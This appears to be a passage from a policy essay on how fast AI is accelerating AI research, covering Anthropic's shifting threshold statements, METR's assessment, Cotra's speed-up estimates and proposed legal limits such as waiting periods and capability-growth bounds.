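After a year of data and eleven weeks of unusual access, the best estimate was just under two, with a range extending well above and below that. Public data alone would have been less informative. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. The scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation.

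Anthropic's statements shifted within days. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it reported in a system card that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner argues that these statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the company's direction. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

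Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, had concluded from the public version that Anthropic was already over the line. Cotra also explains why a doubling is a higher bar than it sounds. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' work and compute for experiments matter about equally in finding them, the speed-up of the researchers has to be roughly the square of that:

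2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra guesses about ten times, allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, but is very uncertain. METR had judged a 20-hour horizon too short for a tenfold speed-up, and leading horizons had reportedly reached about 40 hours by the time of Cotra's estimate. This evidence comes from one company and one rough guess, but it fits the idea that a long horizon gives some warning of automated research.

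The word "expect" is the most useful part of Anthropic's threshold because it lets the company act without waiting for benchmark results, which reflect research already done. It is also the hardest part to put into law, because the date then depends on private forecasts, and a company could avoid a legal duty by lowering its forecasts. A statute would need to make developers file their forecasts with the regulator in advance and open their internal scores to an outside assessor. It should also start lighter duties well below a doubling, since nobody can distinguish a factor of 1.9 from a factor of 2.

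### Limits on the growth of capabilities

The pacing debate has moved toward limits that are easier to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that includes a "speed limit" on AI improving AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help build the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. An auditor can check a waiting period against a calendar and the company's usage logs. But someone still has to decide which models count as new frontier models, and could use training compute or task horizon to do so.

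According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act's discussion draft would go further by letting the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in operation. A bound on capabilities, for example, would be hard to check. Suppose the center allowed horizons to grow fourfold a year instead of the current tenfold. A company with a 40-hour model could have a 160-hour model a year later, but testers would need many tasks longer than a working month to tell whether it had stayed within the limit. Because the draft also permits bounds on inputs, the center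 could instead cap research compute and use horizon tests to see whether the cap was working.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon would double five times, to 1,280 hours, before the first bound applied.
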